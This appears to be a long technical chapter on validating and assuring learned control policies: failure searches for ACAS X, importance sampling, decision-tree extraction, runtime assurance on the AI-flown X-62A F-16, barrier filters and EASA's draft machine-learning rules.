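| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions among 27,000 paths | 28 | 39 |
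| Starting situations they came from | 10 | 22 |
| Typical pattern | ACAS X alerts too late for aircraft that are climbing or turning fast | TCAS reverses its advice, and delayed responses make the aircraft cross in altitude up to three times |

The counts favour ACAS X, but an algorithm selected the paths they come from, so their ratio does not measure relative risk. Better evidence comes from FAA figures for large sets of simulated encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% and issued about half as many alerts. ACAS X avoids many unnecessary alerts by alerting later, but the paired search shows that this leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing at 80 feet per second. RTCA, a US standards body, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018.

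### Sorting accidents into failure modes

Thousands of failures are too many to sort by hand. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) sort them automatically with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether a statement about events over time is true, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". A program searches for short questions that separate the groups cleanly, so every group of near collisions comes with a description that an engineer can read. A Stanford thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, instead searches for descriptions of disturbances that cause failures, so each description can also generate new test cases.

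Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck. Its planner combines rules with an optimiser, so it is not a learned policy either. The tests added errors to the perceived position of a car cutting in ahead of the truck. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while errors chosen by adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset, and grouped the errors into three modes. When they replayed the typical error pattern of each mode, the truck crashed again.

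A second method repeatedly trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, on the most dangerous error patterns found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and much more probable than those from the stress test. The stress test was designed to find the likeliest failure, but it had converged on one pattern and missed these more probable ones.

Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided each of the nine collisions. Full braking would not have prevented four of them, so they attributed only the other five to the planner. An alarm based on the predicted time to collision would have sounded 2.24 seconds before impact on average, compared with 0.23 seconds for an alarm based on the braking needed.

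Research on learned robot policies has made more progress on detecting failures than on estimating how likely they are. *I-FailSense* (2025) describes RoboMD, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the failure modes of robots that handle objects. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) looks for warning signs inside the network and records when each failure occurs. In a task where two arms lift a pot, 58 of 91 failures came after both arms had grasped it. In another task, all 24 failures ended with the arm short of the bell it was meant to press.

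*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a runtime monitor that detects two kinds of failure. It detects erratic behaviour by measuring statistical changes in the policy's actions over time, and it uses a vision-language model to judge from the robot's behaviour whether the robot has stopped making progress. According to the paper, there may be other kinds of failure, and Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. Detection at that point may be enough for a robot arm, but an aircraft needs more warning.

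### Putting a number on each mode

The plain way to estimate a failure probability is to simulate N runs with realistic disturbances and count the fraction that fail. Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

estimated probability = (1/N) × sum of p(run)/q(run) over the runs that fail.

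Here p is the realistic distribution. To estimate the probability of one mode, an engineer adds up only the weights of the failures in that mode.

In the small system, a state of zero leaves the range in one step if the bias is above 1 or below −1. These limits are each five standard deviations from zero, and the bias falls outside them with a probability of about 5.7 in ten million. If an engineer centres the random bias on 1 instead of 0, about half of the draws fail, and each failure is given a weight of less than four millionths. With 1,000 draws, the engineer can estimate the probability of a bias above 1 with a typical error of 8%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million draws for the same precision.

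However, these 1,000 draws will almost certainly include none below −1. If the engineer takes the result as the total failure probability, the estimate will be half the true value, and the engineer will not be able to detect the error from the data.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports tests on a pendulum that can fall to either side. A standard importance sampling method sampled falls to one side only and underestimated the failure probability by 54%. The paper's new method trains a network to choose the distribution of disturbances according to the current state. It was also tested on an aircraft collision avoidance system that fails in about 22 of every million simulated encounters. With 50,000 runs, in which plain sampling finds about one failure, the typical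 error was 54% for plain sampling and 18% for the new method. A method based on reinforcement learning underestimated the probability by 91%, which is dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is.

### One complete entry

The entry below uses the first near collision that Lee and colleagues describe. They give it a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which can be used to rank it against other paths but is not the probability of the failure mode, so the likelihood in the entry is invented to show the arithmetic. The severity, detection and fallback are suggestions.

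| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Vertical advice to avoid another aircraft |
| Failure mode | The advisory points the wrong way after the aircraft cross in altitude |
| Cause | The aircraft cross during the five seconds between the advisory and the pilot's response |
| Effect | The pilot climbs towards the aircraft above; near mid-air collision 36 seconds into the encounter |
| Severity | Catastrophic if the aircraft collide |
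| Likelihood | 1 in 100,000 encounters: the weights of this mode's failures add up to 0.5 over 50,000 runs |
| Detection | The aircraft swap altitude order while an advisory awaits a response; ACAS X already tracks both altitudes, though it receives the other aircraft's only in 25-foot steps |
| Fallback | Reverse the advisory at least 16 seconds before the closest approach; after that, the crew may have to see the other aircraft and turn |
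| Evidence | The sequence of seeds, which replays the encounter exactly |

The 16-second figure is for an aircraft that is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and has just reached the altitude of the other, which is flying level. The aircraft rises another 75 feet in the three seconds before the pilot responds to the reversal. Turning the climb into an equally fast descent takes about six seconds at the expected acceleration of a quarter of a g, and getting 100 feet below the other aircraft, enough to avoid a near collision, takes seven more. ACAS X usually issues its first advisory 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, so in some encounters the deadline for a reversal passes before the pilot has responded to that advisory. In the simulated encounter, ACAS X reversed its advice too late.

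### Readable copies of a policy

A failure entry for a learned policy can describe the circumstances of a bad action without explaining why the network chose it. One remedy is to train a simpler model to imitate the network and then read the simpler model. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with a method called VIPER, which produces a decision tree:

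1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these records, with more weight on states where a wrong action would cost the most.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records, fit a new tree and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because the tree's mistakes can lead it into states that the network never visits. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score in the video game Pong, while an older method that ignored the severity of mistakes needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart.

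*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can work through a deep VIPER tree in their head. This criticism is fair for the tree as a whole, but an engineer can still follow the path to a single action.

In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a tree to explain a controller that responds to a reactor fault. When a submarine reactor loses a coolant pump, water can still circulate because hot water rises, but the flow is hard to model and changes as the vessel tilts. They trained a policy in a simplified simulator with eight heaters in place of the reactor. The policy had to keep as many heaters on as possible without overheating either of the two cooling loops.

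The policy receives seven inputs: the tilt angle, and the current and two previous temperatures of each loop. The tree receives only the two current temperatures. At a depth of 11, the tree matched up to 97% of the policy's actions. Montana and colleagues say that dropping five inputs makes the tree easier to interpret but unusable for control.

The tree still showed that the policy turns on all the heaters when one loop is hot and the other much cooler. Montana and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the physics keeps the two temperatures close together. But a broken temperature sensor could report such a difference, and the policy might then heat a reactor that is already too hot. The failure analysis should include this case and a test that injects the sensor fault.

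A copy that matches the policy on 97% or even 99% of steps can still differ from it somewhere in many runs. If mismatches are independent, a copy that matches 99% of steps matches all of a 200-step run with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and at 97% the probability falls to 0.2%. Real mismatches probably cluster near the points where the policy switches actions. If they came in bursts of ten, a 99% copy would match about 82% of runs completely. Many mismatches are also harmless because the next action corrects them. The percentage is therefore of little use without a list of where the copy differs and what happens next.

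### What an empty search is worth

The main objection to this approach is that finding no failure does not rule out failures in cases the search did not examine. The search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether none was possible or the algorithm missed one.

Corso and colleagues describe measuring test coverage by the largest gap between tested points or by how evenly the points are spread. These measures work for a few variables but not for long sequences. Delecki and colleagues studied a collision avoidance problem with one disturbance at each of 40 steps. Even if each disturbance could only be high or low, there would be about 1.1 trillion sequences, and 50,000 runs would cover at most one in 22 million. Covering the physical states is easier, but some states are unreachable, so full coverage may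 be impossible. Testers can stop when new runs add little coverage, but they may still have missed a rare failure.

Confidence bounds are a better answer. If the true failure probability is p, then N random runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The truck's 2,000 runs without a collision therefore show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.15% of such runs end in one. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, but it is a poor choice here because it gives a limit of 3%. To show a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs with the exact formula and 1.8 trillion with Hoeffding's. (A later section applies similar arithmetic to test miles for driverless cars.)

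These bounds require runs whose disturbances are drawn at random from a realistic model. An adaptive search chooses its own runs, so its 82 empty results don't support such a bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimator with a guarantee of this kind for a finite number of runs. Even then, the bound covers only disturbances in the model.

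The remaining reply is to verify the readable copy instead of the network, which is much easier. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change at five points in Pong before the chosen action changed. When the readable copy was a tree, each point took under three seconds. For a network, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the points and ran out of time on the fifth.

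In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which its paddle could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues added one rule to the tree and then proved that it never loses. The proof does not cover the network, which may have faults of its own.

The safest way to use such a proof is to deploy the tree instead of the network, though the tree may perform somewhat worse. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Many regulators would probably accept that loss of about 4% in exchange for a controller they can check. This option won't work for the reactor policy, because the published tree cannot control the system.

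## A fighter aircraft flown by a learned policy behind a safety monitor

Replacing a network with a tree that a solver can check works only if some tree performs well enough. If none does, engineers can leave the network in control and add a simpler component that takes over before the network causes harm. This is called runtime assurance. Its best-known use with a learned policy is on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it.

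### Learned agents in an F-16

The Air Force's Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has used this two-seat aircraft to test control schemes for more than two decades. In December 2022, learned policies, which the Air Force calls agents, flew it for the first time. They made 12 flights in 16 days, according to the base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Some agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range, and others fought them in dogfights at close range. The agents directly controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres.

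The dogfighting agents came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. They trained by reinforcement learning in billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits, so an agent could win without penalty using a manoeuvre that would have broken a real F-16. The developers added those limits before the first live flight.

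In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally met nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. (Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the 21 flights before the dogfights, so the total may be higher.)

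Several layers of protection surrounded the agents. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, gives some of the numerical limits, and The Air Current describes the automatic "safety trips".

| Layer | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own training | Structural loads, airspace boundaries, closing speed | The agent should steer away |
| "Knock-it-off" criteria | Altitude below 10,000 feet, or less than 1,000 feet from another aircraft | The engagement stops |
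| Safety trips | More than 200 limits on the aircraft | The system disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot |
| Safety pilots on board | Anything that looks wrong to them | A pilot disconnects the agent |

### What the officials reported

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* quotes the school's commandant, James Valpiani, as saying there were no violations of the training rules. These rules set the safety and ethical norms for air combat practice. Officials kept the results of the fights secret.

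These reports are encouraging, but they omit how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent, which is the figure most relevant to the safety monitor. A trip acts when the aircraft approaches a limit, often before a pilot would need to intervene, so an agent could trigger one on every flight without anyone touching the switch.

Twenty-one flights without a violation are too few to show that the AI flew just as safely as a human pilot, although FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* draws that conclusion from them. By the arithmetic in the previous section, they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations on up to 13% of flights. That bound assumes the same software on every flight, but the team was changing thousands of lines of code between flights.

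The safety pilots' switch also can't have offered much protection at the closest approach. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would meet in 1.1 seconds. Safety in those passes must have depended mainly on the agent, the human opponent and how the testers had arranged the encounter.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat during a mock fight. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, and that there had been about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight. Shield AI's limit is also 1,000 feet, so the reported distance may be rounded, or the flight may have had a different limit.

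### The programme in 2026

The Air Force has since given the agents harder tasks. In tests announced in February 2026, a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles at more than 100 test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the project also tried monitoring algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. This comparison could give an earlier warning than a limit on the aircraft, since an agent may start to behave oddly long before the aircraft reaches the limit.

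In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested enhanced safety rules for keeping agents within limits set by the operator.

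By July 2026, an agent was also flying an F-16 from the regular fleet. DARPA (2026) says engineers added a control kit to a group of these aircraft without altering their core software, and that the pilot can move between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA doesn't mention automatic trips like the X-62A's in the announcement. If these aircraft have only the switch, they depend much more on an alert pilot than the X-62A does.

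### A proof that leaves the network out

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the general method. An untrusted controller, such as a network, does the work, and a trusted fallback stands ready to replace it. (Independent shutdown systems in industrial plants, which a later section covers, follow a similar idea.) In the simplest version, the following cycle repeats many times a second:

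1. The untrusted controller outputs an action.
2. A monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state that this action would lead to.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, a switch lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, the switch discards the action and applies the fallback's action.

A state is recoverable if the fallback would keep the system within its limits after taking over there. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it never breaks its limits, because every step leads to another recoverable state. When the switch lets the network's action through, the monitor has just checked that the next state is recoverable. When the fallback acts, the next state is recoverable because the fallback is already on a safe path.

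This argument doesn't depend on the network and would hold even if its outputs were random. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which can be ordinary software with requirements and traceable code, and they don't have to repeat the work when the network changes. The X-62A's safety trips follow the same logic, though confidence in them comes from flight experience since the late 1990s rather than a theorem. Because the team left the trips unchanged, it could revise an agent and fly it again within hours, whereas the FAA's roadmap calls for new assurance of every retrained network. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test so far had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying a normal F-16.

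The proof covers only the limits that the monitor enforces. If the main controller issued random commands, the aircraft would spend most of its flight under fallback control. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

The monitor can identify recoverable states in two ways. Engineers can compute the whole set in advance, for example with a Lyapunov function, but as with the quadrotor, this gets hard as the number of state variables grows. Or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state at every step. Simulating one path takes little computation even for a complicated aircraft, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise and model errors as the path gets longer.

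### Why the monitor must act at 50 metres

A car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s. Its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must act by the time the wall is 50 metres away.

That figure assumes a steady speed during the delay. If the network is accelerating the car at 3 m/s² when the monitor acts, and the acceleration continues until the brakes respond, the car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 46.2 metres to stop, for a total of 56.6 metres. The proof therefore needs one fact about the untrusted side, the strongest acceleration it can produce, which depends on the engine and not on the network's weights.

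The monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks. If it checks every tenth of a second, a car at a steady 20 m/s moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must act at any reading below 52 metres.

All of this can fail if the model is wrong. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², a car whose monitor acts at 50 metres hits the wall at 12.6 m/s. Engineers can design for the wet road by raising the threshold to 77 metres, but the monitor will then interrupt a lot of safe driving on dry days.

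### Changing an action as little as possible

A switch replaces the network's action completely, while a barrier-function filter searches for the permitted action closest to the network's. An action is permitted if it satisfies the barrier condition from the pendulum section, which limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink.

For the car, ignoring the brake delay, let h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. This is the distance that would remain after a full stop. With acceleration a, h changes at a rate of −v − va/5, and requiring this rate to be at least −αh gives

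a ≤ 5αh/v − 5.

The table is for α = 1 per second, a speed of 20 m/s, and a hypothetical network that always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Distance to wall (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Filter's output | Output with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 40 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switch. If the network were already braking at 3 m/s² at 50 metres, the filter would change nothing. A smaller α would make the filter intervene at a greater distance.

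With several controls, such as steering and braking, the filter chooses the action with the smallest squared difference from the network's action, subject to the barrier conditions. The computer has to solve this small optimisation problem at every step, and the problem must have a solution. With only the first barrier, the car always has one, because full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more. But if a truck is close behind and a second barrier limits braking to 3 m/s², there may be no solution. At 44 metres from the wall, the first barrier requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder, so no action satisfies both.

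Hobbs and colleagues say that such filters avoid chatter, the abrupt back-and-forth that a switch can cause. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the filters' problems, along with the computation they require, and favors a switch when computing power and time are limited. Both may be right, because the smoothness follows from continuous-time equations, while a real filter acts at intervals and can overcorrect near the boundary.

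### Ground collision avoidance and a standard for drones

Runtime assurance was protecting F-16s from human error well before learned agents flew one. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path, plus a buffer, would meet the terrain. It always rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5g.

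In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Preventing collisions is only the system's third requirement, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not act during refuelling or landing, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues say the order of these requirements was critical to the system's acceptance. To decide what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull out when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that a recovery starting within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment doesn't count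 as interference.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the general method into F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. The first version describes a switch between an untrusted function and one or more recovery functions, each with its own monitor, and the second version also allows other kinds of filter. An aircraft might have separate recovery functions for terrain, traffic and no-fly zones, and these can conflict. One existing design handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues call the approach a near-term path to certification, which seems fair, although a regulator still has to accept it for each product.

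*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how Collins Aerospace flight-tested a system of this kind. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around another aircraft. The runtime assurance software predicted where each route would lead and where the other aircraft would go, then chose between the two routes. The team tested the system with several encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network.

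The test with the defective network is the most useful of these. If the safety argument doesn't depend on the network, it should hold even with a bad one, and a good network would rarely trigger the switch. Cofer gives no performance figures, so the demonstration is better evidence that engineers can build such a system than that it works reliably. He also describes a case where a solver found a real fault in a Boeing collision avoidance network, which didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This kind of monitor is meant to catch such faults even if no solver has found them.

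### Checking a certificate during operation

A barrier function can itself be a neural network, and proving that it is valid everywhere can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the part that the system could reach soon. At each step, their monitor does the following:

1. It computes every state the system could reach within a set time, using only the physical model and the limits on the controls.
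2. If none of these states is unsafe, it does nothing more.
3. If some are unsafe, it finds the barrier's boundary between the current state and an unsafe one.
4. It checks the barrier condition on the pieces of that boundary within reach. The barrier network is linear on each piece, so the check is quick.
5. If a check fails, it triggers a fallback.

The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new control action every 0.1 seconds. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, an ordinary verification tool had produced no result after two hours. The live monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds across all the networks.

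A violation here means that the certificate is wrong somewhere the satellite could go, not necessarily that an accident is about to happen. A satellite that followed the monitor would have abandoned about half of its approaches with the 20-second horizon and very few with the 4-second horizon, but the shorter horizon would have given the fallback less time to work.

The guarantee also requires every check to finish before the next observation, but the published times are averages, so they don't show that this requirement is met. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the boundary, where there are more pieces to examine, and a late answer would do the most damage there.

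### Faulty sensors and missing fallbacks

If the monitor and the network read the same faulty sensor, both will be wrong. If the car's range sensor reads 10 metres too far, the monitor acts when the wall is only 40 metres away, and the car hits it at 10 m/s. Engineers can allow for a known error by raising the threshold to 60 metres, but a broken sensor can be wrong by any amount.

The usual reply is to monitor the sensors too, using software that checks whether each component is still sending data and whether its readings are plausible. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failure in an F-16's navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The requirements therefore forbid Auto GCAS to act when a system it depends on has failed. That is sensible when the pilot is awake, but it leaves an unconscious pilot unprotected. For a learned controller,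 losing the monitor should probably be a reason to hand over to the fallback, provided the fallback doesn't need the failed sensor.

Some systems have no safe fallback. A car can stop and a helicopter can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle. The runway steering system in the cruise-altitude section had an alarm but no specified way to steer the aircraft afterwards. The X-62A's last fallback is a human pilot, which an uncrewed aircraft doesn't have. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes a three-hour flight of such an aircraft behind a "multi-layer safety framework", so engineers are at least working on the problem.

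Hobbs and colleagues describe a partial solution in which the system always keeps one escape path it has already checked. Any planner, even another neural network, can propose new paths, but the monitor accepts only those that are safe and end somewhere the system can remain. If the planner fails, the system follows the last accepted path. This works well around fixed obstacles, but in a dogfight the check also depends on a prediction of what the other pilot will do.

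### Frequent takeovers and puzzled pilots

If the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, a network that keeps accelerating towards the wall will set off a long series of short, hard stops, which wear out the brakes and are unpleasant for passengers. A latched switch avoids this by staying with the fallback until some condition is met, such as the car coming to rest or a person resetting the system, but the network does no useful work in the meantime. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

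A better remedy is to train the network so that it rarely reaches a limit. Shield AI's test pilots complained that an agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance. The engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. Counting safety trips in each version would show whether such changes help, which is another reason to publish the number.

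Even a correct takeover can alarm the pilot. Gray said that after a safety trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", and that the pilot almost has to take a breath and wait. An experienced test pilot knows this, but someone else might grab the controls and make things worse. Auto GCAS earned pilots' trust partly because its one manoeuvre is what they would have done, and because the head-up display shows when it is acting. But one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

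## Europe's proposed aviation rules for machine learning

Companies that build civil aircraft in Europe need approval from EASA, whereas the US Air Force can decide for itself whether to fly a learned agent behind a safety monitor. The FAA is working out its requirements one project at a time, but EASA has tried to write its own down in advance, in three long texts since 2024. EASA mostly asks companies to document a system's limits, including the conditions in which it should work, how well it performs there, and who or what takes over when it fails. A formal proof can serve as evidence for some of EASA's objectives, but the agency doesn't require one.

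### Three texts

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, with guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The foreword says the paper isn't yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but EASA can make its objectives binding on a particular project. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation document from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, explains that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning. To address this, EASA issued a special condition in April 2022 that turns the concept paper's objectives into requirements for the applicant.

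In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). In June 2026, it released proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and systems that operate with no person present.

| Text | Status | Techniques | AI levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | Machine learning, mainly supervised and finished before service | 1 and 2 |
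| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies still pending in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning | 1 and 2 |
| Proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 |

(Unsupervised learning finds patterns in data that come without right answers.)

Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EASA was already applying its guidance to several companies' applications and that the first formal approvals should come by the end of that year. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes AI assistance for aircrew as something industry is exploring and mentions no approved product.

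### How much authority the machine has

EASA sorts systems by how much they decide. The definitions below follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3.

| Level | What the AI does | A system that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that sorts sensor data for later use |
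| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | A camera system that highlights the runway in fog |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | The cruise-altitude network |
| 2A | Carries out actions towards a person's goal; the person can always override it | A taxiing system that the pilot watches |
| 2B | The same, but as a teammate that shares the goal and its view of the situation | An AI copilot that divides tasks with the captain |
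| 3A | Has full authority; a person at a distance steps in when alerted | A drone that avoids traffic by itself, with a remote pilot on call |
| 3B | Has full authority, with no person involved | The runway steering system, if nobody can override it |

The AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D. A system at AI level 1 can still be dangerous if a pilot in fog has only its advice to rely on.

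The line between levels 2 and 3 depends on whether the person can intervene in practice. The X-62A's safety pilots could disconnect an agent at any moment, which would put a civil equivalent at level 2, but being able to disconnect it can't have helped much at the closest approach. EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

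For now the assurance level is the tighter restriction. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only applications in which the learned components are below levels A and B. It also does not relax this limit for a network that is only a small part of a larger system. EASA would therefore not yet accept the runway steering system, which is at level A, even with a proof.

### Learning assurance and the W

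Learning assurance covers all the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and be robust.

Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements running down the left side to the code and tests running back up the right. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W:

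1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those of the whole system and declare the conditions in which it must work.
2. They collect and label data, check them against written quality criteria, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose a type of model, a training procedure and measures of success, and train the model.
4. They check the trained model on data that training did not use.
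5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They verify the converted model inside the real equipment, review the data and the learning independently, and test the whole against the original requirements.

The fourth step is the middle peak of the W. The fifth is necessary because models are usually trained on powerful machines, with software that would never run on certified avionics. If the company later changes the aircraft's computer, it must work out which objectives it has to meet again.

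Developers also have to keep enough records for an investigator to reconstruct how any version of the model was produced, starting from the raw data. Even with these records, a reviewer cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement.

### A number for unseen inputs

Objective LM-04 of the concept paper calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training data.

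One classical bound works by counting. Suppose training picks one model out of M possible ones to fit n examples, drawn at random from the conditions of use. Then, with 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on the training data by at most

√((ln M + ln 20) / 2n).

The more models there are to choose from, the easier it is to find one that fits the examples by luck. If the two-neuron controller from the first section stores each of its two weights in 8 bits, there are 65,536 possible controllers, and 1,000 examples give a margin of 8.4 percentage points. One ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants. If each is stored in 32 bits, a million examples give a margin of 38 points, so even if the network matched the table on every training example, the bound does not rule out errors on more than a third of new ones. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 1.5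 billion examples.

Testing the finished network on fresh examples takes far less data. The network was not trained on these examples, so M drops out of the formula, and about 15,000 of them give a margin of one percentage point for a network of any size.

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for meeting objectives like this one. The project's final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), reviewed the more refined bounds and found pitfalls in them too. Some bounds based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an engineer who used them to choose between two networks might well pick the worse one.

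Even a good bound of this type limits only the average error. A network with a 1% error rate could still fail every time in one rare kind of encounter, provided that kind makes up no more than 1% of the data. Collins's cell-by-cell method limits the worst error, which a safety engineer would prefer, but it works only for a few inputs. LM-04 appears to accept either. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

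### Robustness, and two meanings of stability

MLEAP's third task was to find ways to check that a model is acceptably robust and that its performance stays stable when the data are corrupted. The inputs to consider include ordinary noise, outliers, unusual combinations of conditions, and attacks designed to mislead the model.

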